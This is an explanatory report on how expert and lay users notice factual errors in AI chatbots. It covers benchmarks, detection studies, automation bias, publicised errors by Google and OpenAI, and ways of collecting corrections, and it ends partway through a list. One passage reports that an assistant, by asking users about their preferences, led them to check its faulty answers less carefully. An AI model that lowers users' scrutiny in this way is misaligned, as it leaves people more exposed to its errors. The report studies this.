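# Expert Users as Finders of Factual Errors in AI Models

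## Factual errors in deployed models and the path from error to correction

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on almost any subject, and some of what they write is false. The developers of the underlying language models test for such errors, but no test covers everything people ask about. Expert users fill part of this gap because they can often tell when an answer in their field is wrong. If they report the error, the developer can check it and correct the model or the product around it.

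In a hypothetical case, a tax lawyer asks a chatbot when a small partnership must file its annual return. The chatbot gives a date that is a month too late, in the same even tone as its other answers. The lawyer has filed dozens of these returns and sees the mistake at once. Over the same few weeks, a hundred small-business owners ask the same question, get the same date and put it in their calendars. Some of them will pay a penalty and may never connect it with the chatbot. Unless the lawyer reports the mistake, the developer will have no record that anything went wrong in any of the 101 conversations.

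### What counts as a factual error

A factual error is a false statement about the world in a model's answer, whether the model guessed, repeated a mistake from a web page or misstated correct information. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines the more familiar term, "hallucination", as "plausible but false statements generated by language models" and attributes hallucinations to training and testing that reward guessing. The term "factual error" suits users because it doesn't imply a cause, and they see only the result.

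An expert user knows the field in question well enough to judge an answer without looking it up, and a lay user does not. A correction is any signal from a user that a statement is false, even if the user is mistaken or doesn't give the right answer. Both "that's wrong" and a paragraph from a lawyer citing the rule are corrections.

Expertise in this sense is specific to a field. A lawyer who spots a wrong deadline may ask the same chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and is then as exposed to errors as anyone else. A bakery owner would catch a wrong proving temperature that the lawyer would accept. A developer therefore cannot sort its customers once into experts and non-experts, because who counts as an expert depends on the question. In an extreme example from OpenAI, the only experts were one researcher, Adam Tauman Kalai, and a few of his relatives. Kalai and his fellow researchers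 asked a widely used chatbot for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates.

The example is odd, but OpenAI's account of where errors come from suggests that it is not an isolated case. Models learn spelling almost perfectly because it follows regular patterns. An arbitrary fact that few documents mention follows no pattern, and a model cannot work it out from other facts. If that is right, errors should concentrate in details that only specialists know, such as the filing date for an uncommon form, which, like Kalai's birthday and unlike the capital of France, appears in few documents.

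Some of the errors that users report are outdated facts, which need different handling from other errors. If a legislature moved a legal deadline last spring and a chatbot still gives the old date, the answer is wrong now but was right when the developer gathered the training data. The remedy is to give the chatbot access to current information. A correction can also be outdated, as when a lawyer who learned the rule ten years ago objects to an answer that is right. Both the answer and the correction need a date before anyone can judge them.

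Disputed questions are harder because the developer has no fact to put in place of the model's answer. Two competent tax lawyers, for example, can read the same statute and disagree about whether an expense is deductible, so a user who calls the chatbot's answer wrong is taking a side. The chatbot does make a factual error if it presents the point as settled, because that is a false claim about the state of the law. Matters of taste are simpler, since an answer can be too long or too cautious without containing a false sentence. Developers still have to separate complaints about taste from reports of factual errors, because users may well press the same button for both.

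### How developers measure factuality without users

Much of the published measurement of factual errors uses sets of questions with known answers. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, and a model grader (a language model that judges another model's answers) marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer about half. Ranking the two models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

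Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report published alongside the models, uses a score that subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones and gives nothing for abstaining. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that models answer without web access. This score does not show how often the model gives a wrong answer, which a lay user would care about. A model would score 0.57 if it answered 70% of the questions correctly and 13% incorrectly, or if it answered 57% correctly and admitted that it did not know the rest.

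A question must be easy to mark to enter such a set. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for Google's 2,104 general-knowledge questions. Each must ask for a single fact with one short, unambiguous answer. The fact must be permanent or tied to a stated date, and a Wikipedia page must support it. Three annotators checked each question and answer against the web and marked the answer inaccurate if the topic was disputed or they found nothing online to support it. For a companion set that allows web search, raters also considered whether the answer was likely to change within five years.

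These rules are sensible for marking, but together they would probably exclude the lawyer's question, because the deadline can change from year to year, depends on the type and location of the business, and is set by a tax code. The rules also exclude unpublished knowledge that practitioners have. Expert users can catch errors in this area that an annotator could not find with a search engine.

Even the questions that pass can have wrong answers in the key. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found such errors in SimpleQA, along with heavy repetition, including 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. It cut the set to 1,000 questions, mostly to remove duplicates, balance topics and respect website owners' restrictions on crawling. But of the 1,218 questions that remained before sources were compared, it dropped 145, about 12%, because the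 question was ambiguous or the sources gave conflicting answers. Each SimpleQA question was meant to have one right answer and came with web references from at least two raters.

Model graders can also check answers to samples of real users' questions, not only quiz questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which a grader with web access looked for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI described the procedure in more detail for a related test on public prompts. One run of a model lists the factual claims in an answer. Other runs take the claims in batches of ten, search the web and mark each claim true, false or unsure.

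The results are either the share of claims that are false or the share of answers with at least one major error, and these figures can differ widely. If 1% of claims were false and each answer contained twenty independent claims, about 18% of answers would contain at least one false claim.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 that December, reports that with web browsing on, the model's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five fields the company singled out, including "financial and tax" and "legal and regulatory". An error about a filing deadline is therefore much rarer in a recent model with web access than the example of the invented lawyer might suggest. But ChatGPT has so many users that even rare errors affect a large number of people.

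How much to trust such a low error rate depends on the grader. When OpenAI had people independently judge the claims that its GPT-5 grader had extracted, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. Staff who reviewed the disagreements found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is less surprising given that anyone who checks claims outside their own field is a lay user with a search engine. Still, a grader that disagrees with human checkers on a quarter of claims is better suited to ranking two models than to measuring an error rate near 1%. The grader may also repeat the model's mistakes, for example by relying on the same misleading web page that gave the model a wrong deadline. And while every answer has at least one reader, the grader checks only a sample, which may not include any questions about an unusual form.

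The remaining option is to hire people who know the field to write test questions and marking schemes or to check answers. This approach is most developed in health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test built around the ways clinicians use a chatbot. The score measures more than factual accuracy, because it is based on a list of points that a good answer should contain. Long answers have more chances to include those points, so OpenAI deducts marks for length. Such tests also become less useful over time. The original HealthBench is little more than a year old, but OpenAI believes that differences between leading models' scores on it are close to being noise.

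Even specialists don't know everything in their own field. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a dataset from the research organisation FutureHouse, and rewrote them as open-ended, short-answer questions. The questions introduce glaring errors into common published laboratory protocols, describe what happens when someone carries them out, and ask how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42%. An AI lab that hires specialists also has to decide in advance which fields to hire for. Users bring questions that nobody at the lab thought of and facts about their own circumstances that no test writer could have known.

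### The path from error to repair

For a user's knowledge to improve a model, a series of things has to happen in order, and errors drop out at every step.

1. **Someone asks the question.** A model may be disposed to give a wrong date for a form that nobody ever asks about. The harder condition is that an expert has to ask, and people who know a deadline have little reason to look it up. The lawyer in the example was perhaps double-checking, or trying the chatbot out.
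2. **The answer is false.** Models vary from one run to the next, as Kalai's three birthdays show. The lawyer may get the right date on a day when the owners get the wrong one.
3. **The user sees that it is false.** The hundred owners drop out here. So does a lawyer who is skimming, or who works mostly on wills.
4. **The user says so.** The lawyer already has the right date and gains nothing by reporting the wrong one.
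5. **The developer records it.** If the lawyer types "no, it's a month earlier" into the chat, the chatbot may apologise and give the right date, and there the matter ends unless the developer has some way of finding such exchanges among millions of others.
6. **Someone confirms it.** The lawyer could be wrong, or could be right about a different kind of partnership. Somebody has to look, and that takes time and sometimes a second lawyer.
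7. **The developer changes the model or the product.** A confirmed correction may wait months for the next round of training, and a repair that works for one wording of the question can fail for another.

Only a small share of errors is ever corrected, and that share is skewed toward fields whose practitioners use chatbots heavily and like to argue. The developer also can't easily tell what a lack of complaints means. The answer may have been right, or it may have reached only people who could not tell it was wrong. The hundred owners, for example, came away satisfied and might even have rated their answers highly. Collecting reports from users is still attractive because one correction can protect every later user who asks the question, including those who would never have noticed the error. At least one company uses these reports in testing. OpenAI reruns past conversations that users flagged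 for factual errors on its new models.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

Some folklore about newspaper readers is relevant to the step at which the user sees the error. In a talk called "Why Speculate?", the novelist Crichton (2002) said that people who read a newspaper article on a subject they know well find it full of mistakes, sometimes with cause and effect reversed ("wet streets cause rain"). They then turn to the foreign news and read it as if it were more reliable than the article they just read. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it, and admitted that he used a famous name to make the idea sound more important. He thought the habit was peculiar to media, since in ordinary life people soon discount everything said by someone who keeps misleading them.

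Bloggers have applied the idea to AI. In *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, Nielsen rewrites Crichton's passage for chatbots. The user is exasperated by the errors in one answer, then opens a new chat and trusts the next. Nielsen also quotes Wikipedia's description of the effect as a "cognitive bias", which makes an anecdote sound like a laboratory finding. Crichton ran no experiment and told the audience that he would offer bald assertions without factual support.

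A reader who spots errors on a newspaper's science page and still trusts its foreign page may not be making a mistake, because different journalists write the two pages. A chatbot's reliability also varies with the task. Cheng and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on questions it could search the web for and 46.1% on questions about images. If a chatbot gets a filing deadline wrong, that is weak evidence that its medical answers are unreliable, and a user who still trusts them may be weighing it about right.

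Crichton's anecdote also assumes that the expert's complaint is justified. A forum post, *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, discusses a scientist who objected to press headlines about research linking Neanderthal gene variants to sleep patterns. The post judges the headlines acceptable, and more accurate than the title of the scientist's own talk, which implied that the variants keep people up at night when the strongest effects were towards early rising. One case proves little, but it shows that an expert can object to a statement that is arguably true. The anecdote also leaves out the errors that experts miss. A reader who finds three errors in an article cannot know how many others went unnoticed.

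## Who notices factual errors

Readers cannot count the errors they miss, but researchers can plant false statements in a text and check which ones readers notice. The detection rate is the share of false statements that people recognise as false. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of true statements that people reject, because someone who rejects every statement will catch every error.

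When researchers plant errors they wrote themselves, their results also depend less on which model they used. This matters because many experiments use models that are out of date by the time the results appear, and newer models make fewer mistakes.

### Lay users

Shekar and colleagues tested lay users' trust in medical answers with errors that a model had made on its own, in a 2025 NEJM AI study that MIT Media Lab summarises in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers showed 300 people medical answers from either a doctor on an online health platform or a language model that is now old. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants found the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the potentially harmful advice. They did rate the accurate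 AI answers higher than the inaccurate ones, but ratings of trust do not show how many people recognised a given answer as wrong.

A survey from August 2025 comes closer to measuring a detection rate. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, written by the AI service Genspark. The topics were chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever. Five of the exchanges contained inaccurate advice. Participants rejected the inaccurate advice 58% of the time, accepted it 23% of the time and otherwise stayed neutral. They also rejected accurate advice 14% of the time.

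The results varied widely by topic. About 77% of participants rejected the bad advice about heartburn, but only 42% rejected the bad advice about chest pain, where a mistake could be fatal. People who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the chatbot significantly more or less than others. The figures are rough because Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was accurate without a clinician checking it. They also asked participants about accuracy after every exchange, a prompt that people using a chatbot at home do not get.

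People can miss errors even when they have the evidence at hand. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) gave 398 people, nearly all graduates, summaries of four sources about the four-day working week. Participants wrote an essay from the summaries and then judged eight AI-written passages about the same material. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support. Participants could consult the summaries throughout, but the four experimental groups judged only 62% to 66% of passages correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They caught the flaw and correctly identified its type in 38% to 45% of the flawed passages.

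The lowest figure comes from a very small test. Before its main experiment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 people three AI answers each about everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. One answer was correct, one broke a requirement stated in the participant's instructions, and one contained a factual error that contradicted a linked source. Six people noticed the broken requirement and one noticed the factual error. Because so few people caught the factual errors, Zheng and colleagues left them out of the main experiment. To find the factual error, participants had to open the source and compare it with the answer, while the requirement was already in front of them.

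Most lay users don't go that far unless something looks wrong, and fluent writing gives them little reason to suspect anything. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Tentative wording may not help either, since Denecke and Gabarron's participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was hesitant.

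Together, the experiments suggest that lay users catch perhaps around half of errors when asked to judge an answer, and far fewer when finding the error takes an extra step. That is more than the premise that lay users rarely notice errors implies, but still too few to protect the hundred business owners with the wrong filing date, who have no particular reason to doubt it.

### Saying that one checks and finding the error

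Users could make up for gaps in their knowledge by looking things up, and many say they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States by Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service campaigns. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, race, region and income. The survey took place in May 2025, so it describes opinion about the models of that time. About 70% of respondents thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

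Respondents were given an open question about whether, why and how they check the results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. About a quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing the results with other sources, usually through a search engine or a website.

People said they checked because they had seen the AI make mistakes before, or because they needed the answer for work and did not want to look stupid. Those who did not check often said that the task was unimportant or that checking defeated the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick". Others had checked at first but stopped once they trusted the answers. About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. Kelley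 and colleagues warn that this habit fails when errors are hard to spot, because nothing prompts the user to check.

Other surveys are less reassuring. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The two results are hard to reconcile, but part of the difference may come from the wording, since asking people why and how they check prompts them to remember the times when they did.

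Zheng and colleagues' main experiment found a large gap between how often people said they checked AI answers and how often they reported errors. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI in daily life. Each participant received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. Participants could have found the problem by comparing the answer with their own instructions, but they named it in only 30% to 38% of the faulty answers. Some may have noticed it and said nothing, because the experiment's instructions never mentioned errors. That makes the task more like ordinary use than one in which people know they are supposed to judge the answers.

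The experiment also showed that an assistant can lead people to check its answers less carefully without making any false claim. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. They then spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged, although they reported no more general trust in the assistant than the other half. They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked them about.

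In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with answers from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, half of which were wrong, and used a browser extension to log which pages participants opened. Of the participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Checking therefore seems to be more a personal habit than a response to doubtful answers. Opening more of these websites did not predict a correct final answer.

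The choice of questions helps explain this. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had got wrong, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers wrote five new questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread. One question was which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The researchers' answer was Colombia, but the chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela, which a Wikipedia article also ranks above Colombia. A user who checked that article would have become more confident in the error. If better models mostly fail where online sources are misleading, a quick search will catch a smaller share of their errors.

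Asking a second AI system also has problems. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted these tools more than usual. The difference may therefore come from the kind of person who seeks a second opinion, not from the second opinion itself. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers against a document. Participants who saw relevant passages were faster than those who had to read the whole document, and about as accurate. Those who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on the explanation too much and became less accurate.

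### What lay users do catch

People who know nothing about a subject can still notice some errors, most obviously contradictions. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students in autumn 2025. One described a model that jumped from one pin number to another, contradicting itself each time. Others asked the same question again and became suspicious when the answer changed. When statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction does not show which, so the user may report the problem without being able to correct it.

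Users can also judge statements about themselves and their circumstances. Anyone can reject a wrong date for their own birthday, as Adam Kalai did three times. A business owner who has told a chatbot that they run a partnership can object when it describes the rules for sole traders. This may partly explain why more people in Zheng and colleagues' pilot caught the broken requirement than the factual error.

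Users notice other errors when they act on a chatbot's answer and the code fails to run, a menu option does not exist, or a cited article cannot be found. Shoufan and Esmaeil's students reported Arduino code that looked right but did not work, and references to sources that did not exist. Such failures are useful because the user does not have to win an argument with the chatbot. They are not always evidence of a factual error, though, because code may also fail due to a problem on the user's own computer.

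Feedback of this kind can also come too late or not at all. A programmer may learn within seconds that a command does not work, but the business owners will have to wait for a penalty notice. Someone who takes a useless but harmless supplement on a chatbot's advice may feel better anyway and never find out that the advice was wrong.

Lay users also rely on weaker signs of error. Students told Shoufan and Esmaeil that they became suspicious when an answer was too long, too general or without sources. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 58% of the participants who had encountered hallucinations named poor quality as the main sign. But how well an answer is written is not a reliable guide to whether it is true, so people who judge by such signs will raise false alarms as well as miss errors.

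### Knowledge of the field

When people describe the errors they have noticed, many of the examples come from subjects they know. Shoufan and Esmaeil's students mostly mentioned their own subjects or closely related ones, such as programming, mathematics and electrical engineering. About a quarter of the comments concerned general information or unfamiliar topics. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*. Most could judge the accuracy of an answer when they knew the subject, while others relied on outside checks.

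This pattern fits the premise that knowledge of a field helps people notice errors, but does not prove it. Suppose a student asks a chatbot 90 questions about engineering and 10 about everything else. A tenth of the answers in each group contain an error, and the student notices half of the errors in both. The student will remember four or five errors in engineering and at most one elsewhere, even though knowing the subject made no difference. Students use chatbots heavily for their own courses, so this could explain some of the pattern.

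A deeper limitation of self-reports is that people cannot report errors they did not notice. In Ryser and colleagues' survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 68% of those who used language models said they had met a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure respondents wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The 18% cannot rule it out either, since they may have met no errors or may have believed the ones they met. Researchers can distinguish these two cases only by checking the answers in the respondents' past conversations.

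In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten specialists reviewed a model's answers to questions about research, and all ten pointed out incorrect content without being asked to. Five worried that the plausible mistakes would mislead people outside the field. The study had no lay group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the specialists' knowledge helped them find the errors.

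*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had no tutoring experience. Both groups made the same decisions about tutoring, with suggestions from an AI system that was right about 80% of the time. The tutors were less likely to follow the system when it was wrong, but they sometimes rejected correct suggestions. The novices were more accurate overall because they were more willing to follow the system, which was usually right.

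A tutor may reject a wrong suggestion because they know it is wrong, or because they distrust machines in general and would have rejected a correct suggestion too. This complicates the case for experts as finders of errors. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the false-alarm rate, which is how often tutors reject correct suggestions, and surveys about noticed errors do not measure it.

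People can also be wrong about how much they know. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who felt more familiar with the topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Their odds of answering correctly were about a third lower for each standard deviation increase in felt familiarity. Participants rated their familiarity after answering, so some of the feeling may have come from reading the chatbot's fluent explanation. Whatever the cause, self-rated familiarity would be a poor way to pick out experts. A developer that trusted users who said they knew a subject might select people who had just absorbed the error.

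### How experts miss errors

Expertise does not prevent people from following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, so they should have been well prepared to resist this bias.

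Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, now an old model. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three assessors who did not know each physician's group then scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

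The average probably understates the harm from a single wrong recommendation. Only half of the cases in the second group contained an error, so if the errors affected only those cases, the loss on each would be about twice the average. Consulting the chatbot was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so.

The trial may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information, rather than a particular tendency to trust AI. The physicians might have made the same mistakes if a colleague or a textbook had misled them. The trial cannot settle this, because every physician's advice came from ChatGPT. An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), supports the simpler explanation. Physicians in that study often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether the researchers had attributed it to an AI system or to a human. Those with less expertise in the task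 were particularly inclined to agree with the advice.

A physician who adopts a wrong diagnosis, whether through automation bias or ordinary trust in a source, will not report the error to the developer. The finding that less expert physicians deferred more supports a modest version of the premise, that knowledge makes people less likely to be misled but does not fully protect them.

Measured detection rates for clinicians vary widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects several from earlier research. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors and missed omissions about as often as false statements. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words caught 62% on average, but individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%. A report of no errors may therefore be much stronger evidence that an answer is accurate when it comes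 from some specialists than from others.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured false alarms as well as detections. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience reviewed an AI system's 1-to-5 ratings of educational videos on qualities such as pacing and the use of examples. The researchers had changed some ratings by at least two points. They told participants to verify the ratings and not copy them, but did not say that they had changed any. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the ratings that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

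At these rates, the experts would make many mistaken objections wherever errors are rare. If one rating in twenty were wrong, they would raise about four false alarms for every error they caught. The figures do not apply directly to factual errors, because a rating is partly a matter of opinion. The experts agreed only moderately with one another when they scored the videos without AI.

The same experiment also contained a factual error that nobody had planted. The narrator of a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied during a stage called prophase I. It is actually copied before the division begins. The AI system flagged the mistake, while all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them said they lacked the biology knowledge to judge it. The experts specialized in teaching, not biology, and judging the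 video required knowledge of both.

### Probing and relying

These results vary partly because experts use models for different purposes. An expert who is probing a model wants to find out whether it is right, while an expert who is relying on it wants to get something else done. The tax lawyer from the earlier example might do both on the same day. In the morning, the lawyer tests a new chatbot by asking for a filing date they already know, and catches the mistake. In the afternoon, the lawyer asks the chatbot to draft a letter to a client, and the same wrong date appears in it. The lawyer may miss the error this time because they are reading for tone and length.

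Probing can uncover errors that ordinary use would not. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between crowdworkers and older models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing and challenging the model until it made something up. Persistent challengers are not necessarily knowledgeable, since another user challenged accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda.

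Users who look for errors do not always find them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 students on a power engineering course analysed a solution by ChatGPT o1 that contained three mistakes. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. On average, the students found 56% of the mistakes. One student solved the problem without looking at the chatbot's answer, got the same wrong result, and did not know how to proceed. Working out an answer first keeps the chatbot from influencing the user, but it exposes an error only if the user's own answer is right.

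The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial were closer to relying on the chatbot than to probing it. They had limited time to make six diagnoses with its help, and they focused on the patient in each case, as they would at work. None of these experiments had the same experts both probe and rely on the same answers, so they do not show how large the difference between the two is.

Most of the detection rates in these studies come from people whom researchers had asked to judge material with errors in at least a third of it. In ordinary use, nobody asks people to look for errors, and most answers from recent models are right, so detection is probably lower. However, real users have more at stake than paid volunteers and may look harder at an answer that affects their money or health. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents had already stopped checking after a run of good answers. Experts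 may do the same as models improve, and so rely on the model when it makes one of its rarer errors.

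## Collecting corrections from expert users

An expert who notices an error does not have to report it, and often has no obvious place to do so. Developers still learn of some errors, usually because the errors appeared in public and somebody complained.

### Errors that reached developers without a system

In May 2024, Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models. In one example from the research paper, a model found an abnormality on a head scan that the original radiologist's report had missed. The model labeled it an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", but the brain has no basilar ganglia. The basal ganglia help to control movement, the basilar artery supplies the brainstem, and doctors usually treat strokes in the two very differently. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare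 AI made up a body part* (2025), the neurologist Bryan Moore caught the mistake after he saw the authors promoting the paper. He flagged it to Google on LinkedIn and wrote to the authors.

Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post, Corrado and Barral's *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (2024), without saying so, and employees told Moore that "basilar" was a typo. The company restored the original word and added a caption only after Moore complained in public. In the caption, Google describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and maintains that the report's meaning is unchanged. About a year later, the research paper still contained the error.

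The silent edit made the blog post less accurate in one respect, because the figure was supposed to show what the model had written. It also hid a clue that the model may have learned the word from badly transcribed reports. If so, the model may well use it again, but a developer who treats the word as a typo in a blog post has no reason to look for other cases.

Organisations can apply more pressure than one neurologist. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, had wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The investigation followed concerns from health groups, charities and professionals, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*. Search Engine Journal reports that the mental health charity Mind said some summaries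 about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice", and that the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, objected to a summary that listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer.

Within about ten days of the investigation, Google had removed the summaries for some questions about liver tests. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) explains that these summaries gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so readers could wrongly conclude that their results were healthy. Google would not comment on individual removals and said it focused on broad improvements. But slightly reworded versions of the same questions could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Even the correction obtained by a national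 newspaper and several charities therefore depended on how the user phrased the question.

Errors in mathematics have been found faster. On 14 February 2026, OpenAI posted a model's attempts at the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. The company initially thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged the proof incorrect, citing the official commentary on the problems and further community analysis.

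In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably emerge. Someone who finds a wrong sign may not know how many other results depend on it, so the developer has to trace them.

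Anyone could see the errors in these cases. A neurologist can read a company's blog post and a charity can run its own searches, but a chatbot's answer normally appears on one person's screen. Moore also had to know whom to contact and be willing to complain twice. Developers who want to hear from less persistent experts need to make reporting easier.

### Buttons and forms

The simplest channel is a thumbs-down button under the answer. Pressing it takes a second, and the developer can store the rating with the conversation at almost no cost. But a rating alone gives the developer very little information.

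Suppose 10,000 people ask about tax filing deadlines and 100 of them get a wrong date. Two of those 100 are experts who notice the error and give the answer a negative rating. If 1% of everyone else also gives a negative rating because the answer was too long, too cautious or not what they hoped to hear, the developer receives about 102 negative ratings, only two of which concern the wrong date. Someone who knows tax law would have to read all 102 conversations to find those two.

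A short menu that opens after the user presses the button, with an option for factual errors, would remove many of the irrelevant complaints, but the developer still would not know which of twenty sentences the user objected to. Ratings are more useful in bulk, for example for comparing two versions of a model or noticing that complaints about one subject have doubled. They are much less useful for finding errors that only a few people can recognise, because a hundred satisfied business owners can easily outnumber the lawyer who sees the mistake.

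A report form takes longer to fill in but can make a single report useful. A lawyer, for example, can mark the sentence with the wrong date, type the right one and name a source. A reviewer can then check the claim without guessing what the complaint was about.

Each extra question will put some people off, however, and asking for a source may put off the most knowledgeable, because much of what professionals know comes from practice. A lawyer who has filed dozens of returns may be certain of the filing deadline without remembering which section of the tax code sets it. A source field is worth having, but developers who make it compulsory will lose good reports.

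Experts who report an error should not have to supply the right answer, because they can often rule out a claim without knowing what should replace it. A neurologist who reads "basilar ganglia" in a report knows that the term is wrong, but may need to see the scan to tell which structure the report should name.

Forms inside the chat window also exclude people who came across the answer somewhere else. Moore read the Med-Gemini error in published material. An accountant may first hear of a wrong deadline from a client who says a chatbot gave it to them. A public form that accepts a pasted answer or a screenshot would let both report the problem, although the developer might not be able to find the original conversation or confirm which model wrote the answer.

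### Corrections made in conversation

Many users who would never open a form will still type "no, that's wrong" into the chat because they want a better answer. Developers can search their logs for these remarks, which researchers call naturally occurring feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts this feedback into five categories. The table applies them to the tax lawyer.

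| Category | What the lawyer might type | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "I mean the return for a partnership. When is it due?" | The answer did not satisfy the user, perhaps because the question was unclear |
| Objecting with a correction | "No, it's March 15." | There is a specific claim to check |
| Objecting without a correction | "That date is wrong." | The date needs checking, but the user has not supplied another |
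| Asking for clarification | "Does that date apply to partnerships?" | The user may doubt the answer or may simply want to know more |
| Praise | "Great, thanks." | The user is satisfied, whether or not the answer is true |

The second category is the most valuable for finding factual errors, but an expert's doubts can appear in any of the first four. For example, a lawyer who knows that the date does not apply to partnerships may politely ask whether it does.

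To turn such remarks into usable corrections, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Select conversations that the developer has permission to use.
2. Have a language model mark each passage in which the user reacts to an earlier answer, and assign it to a category.
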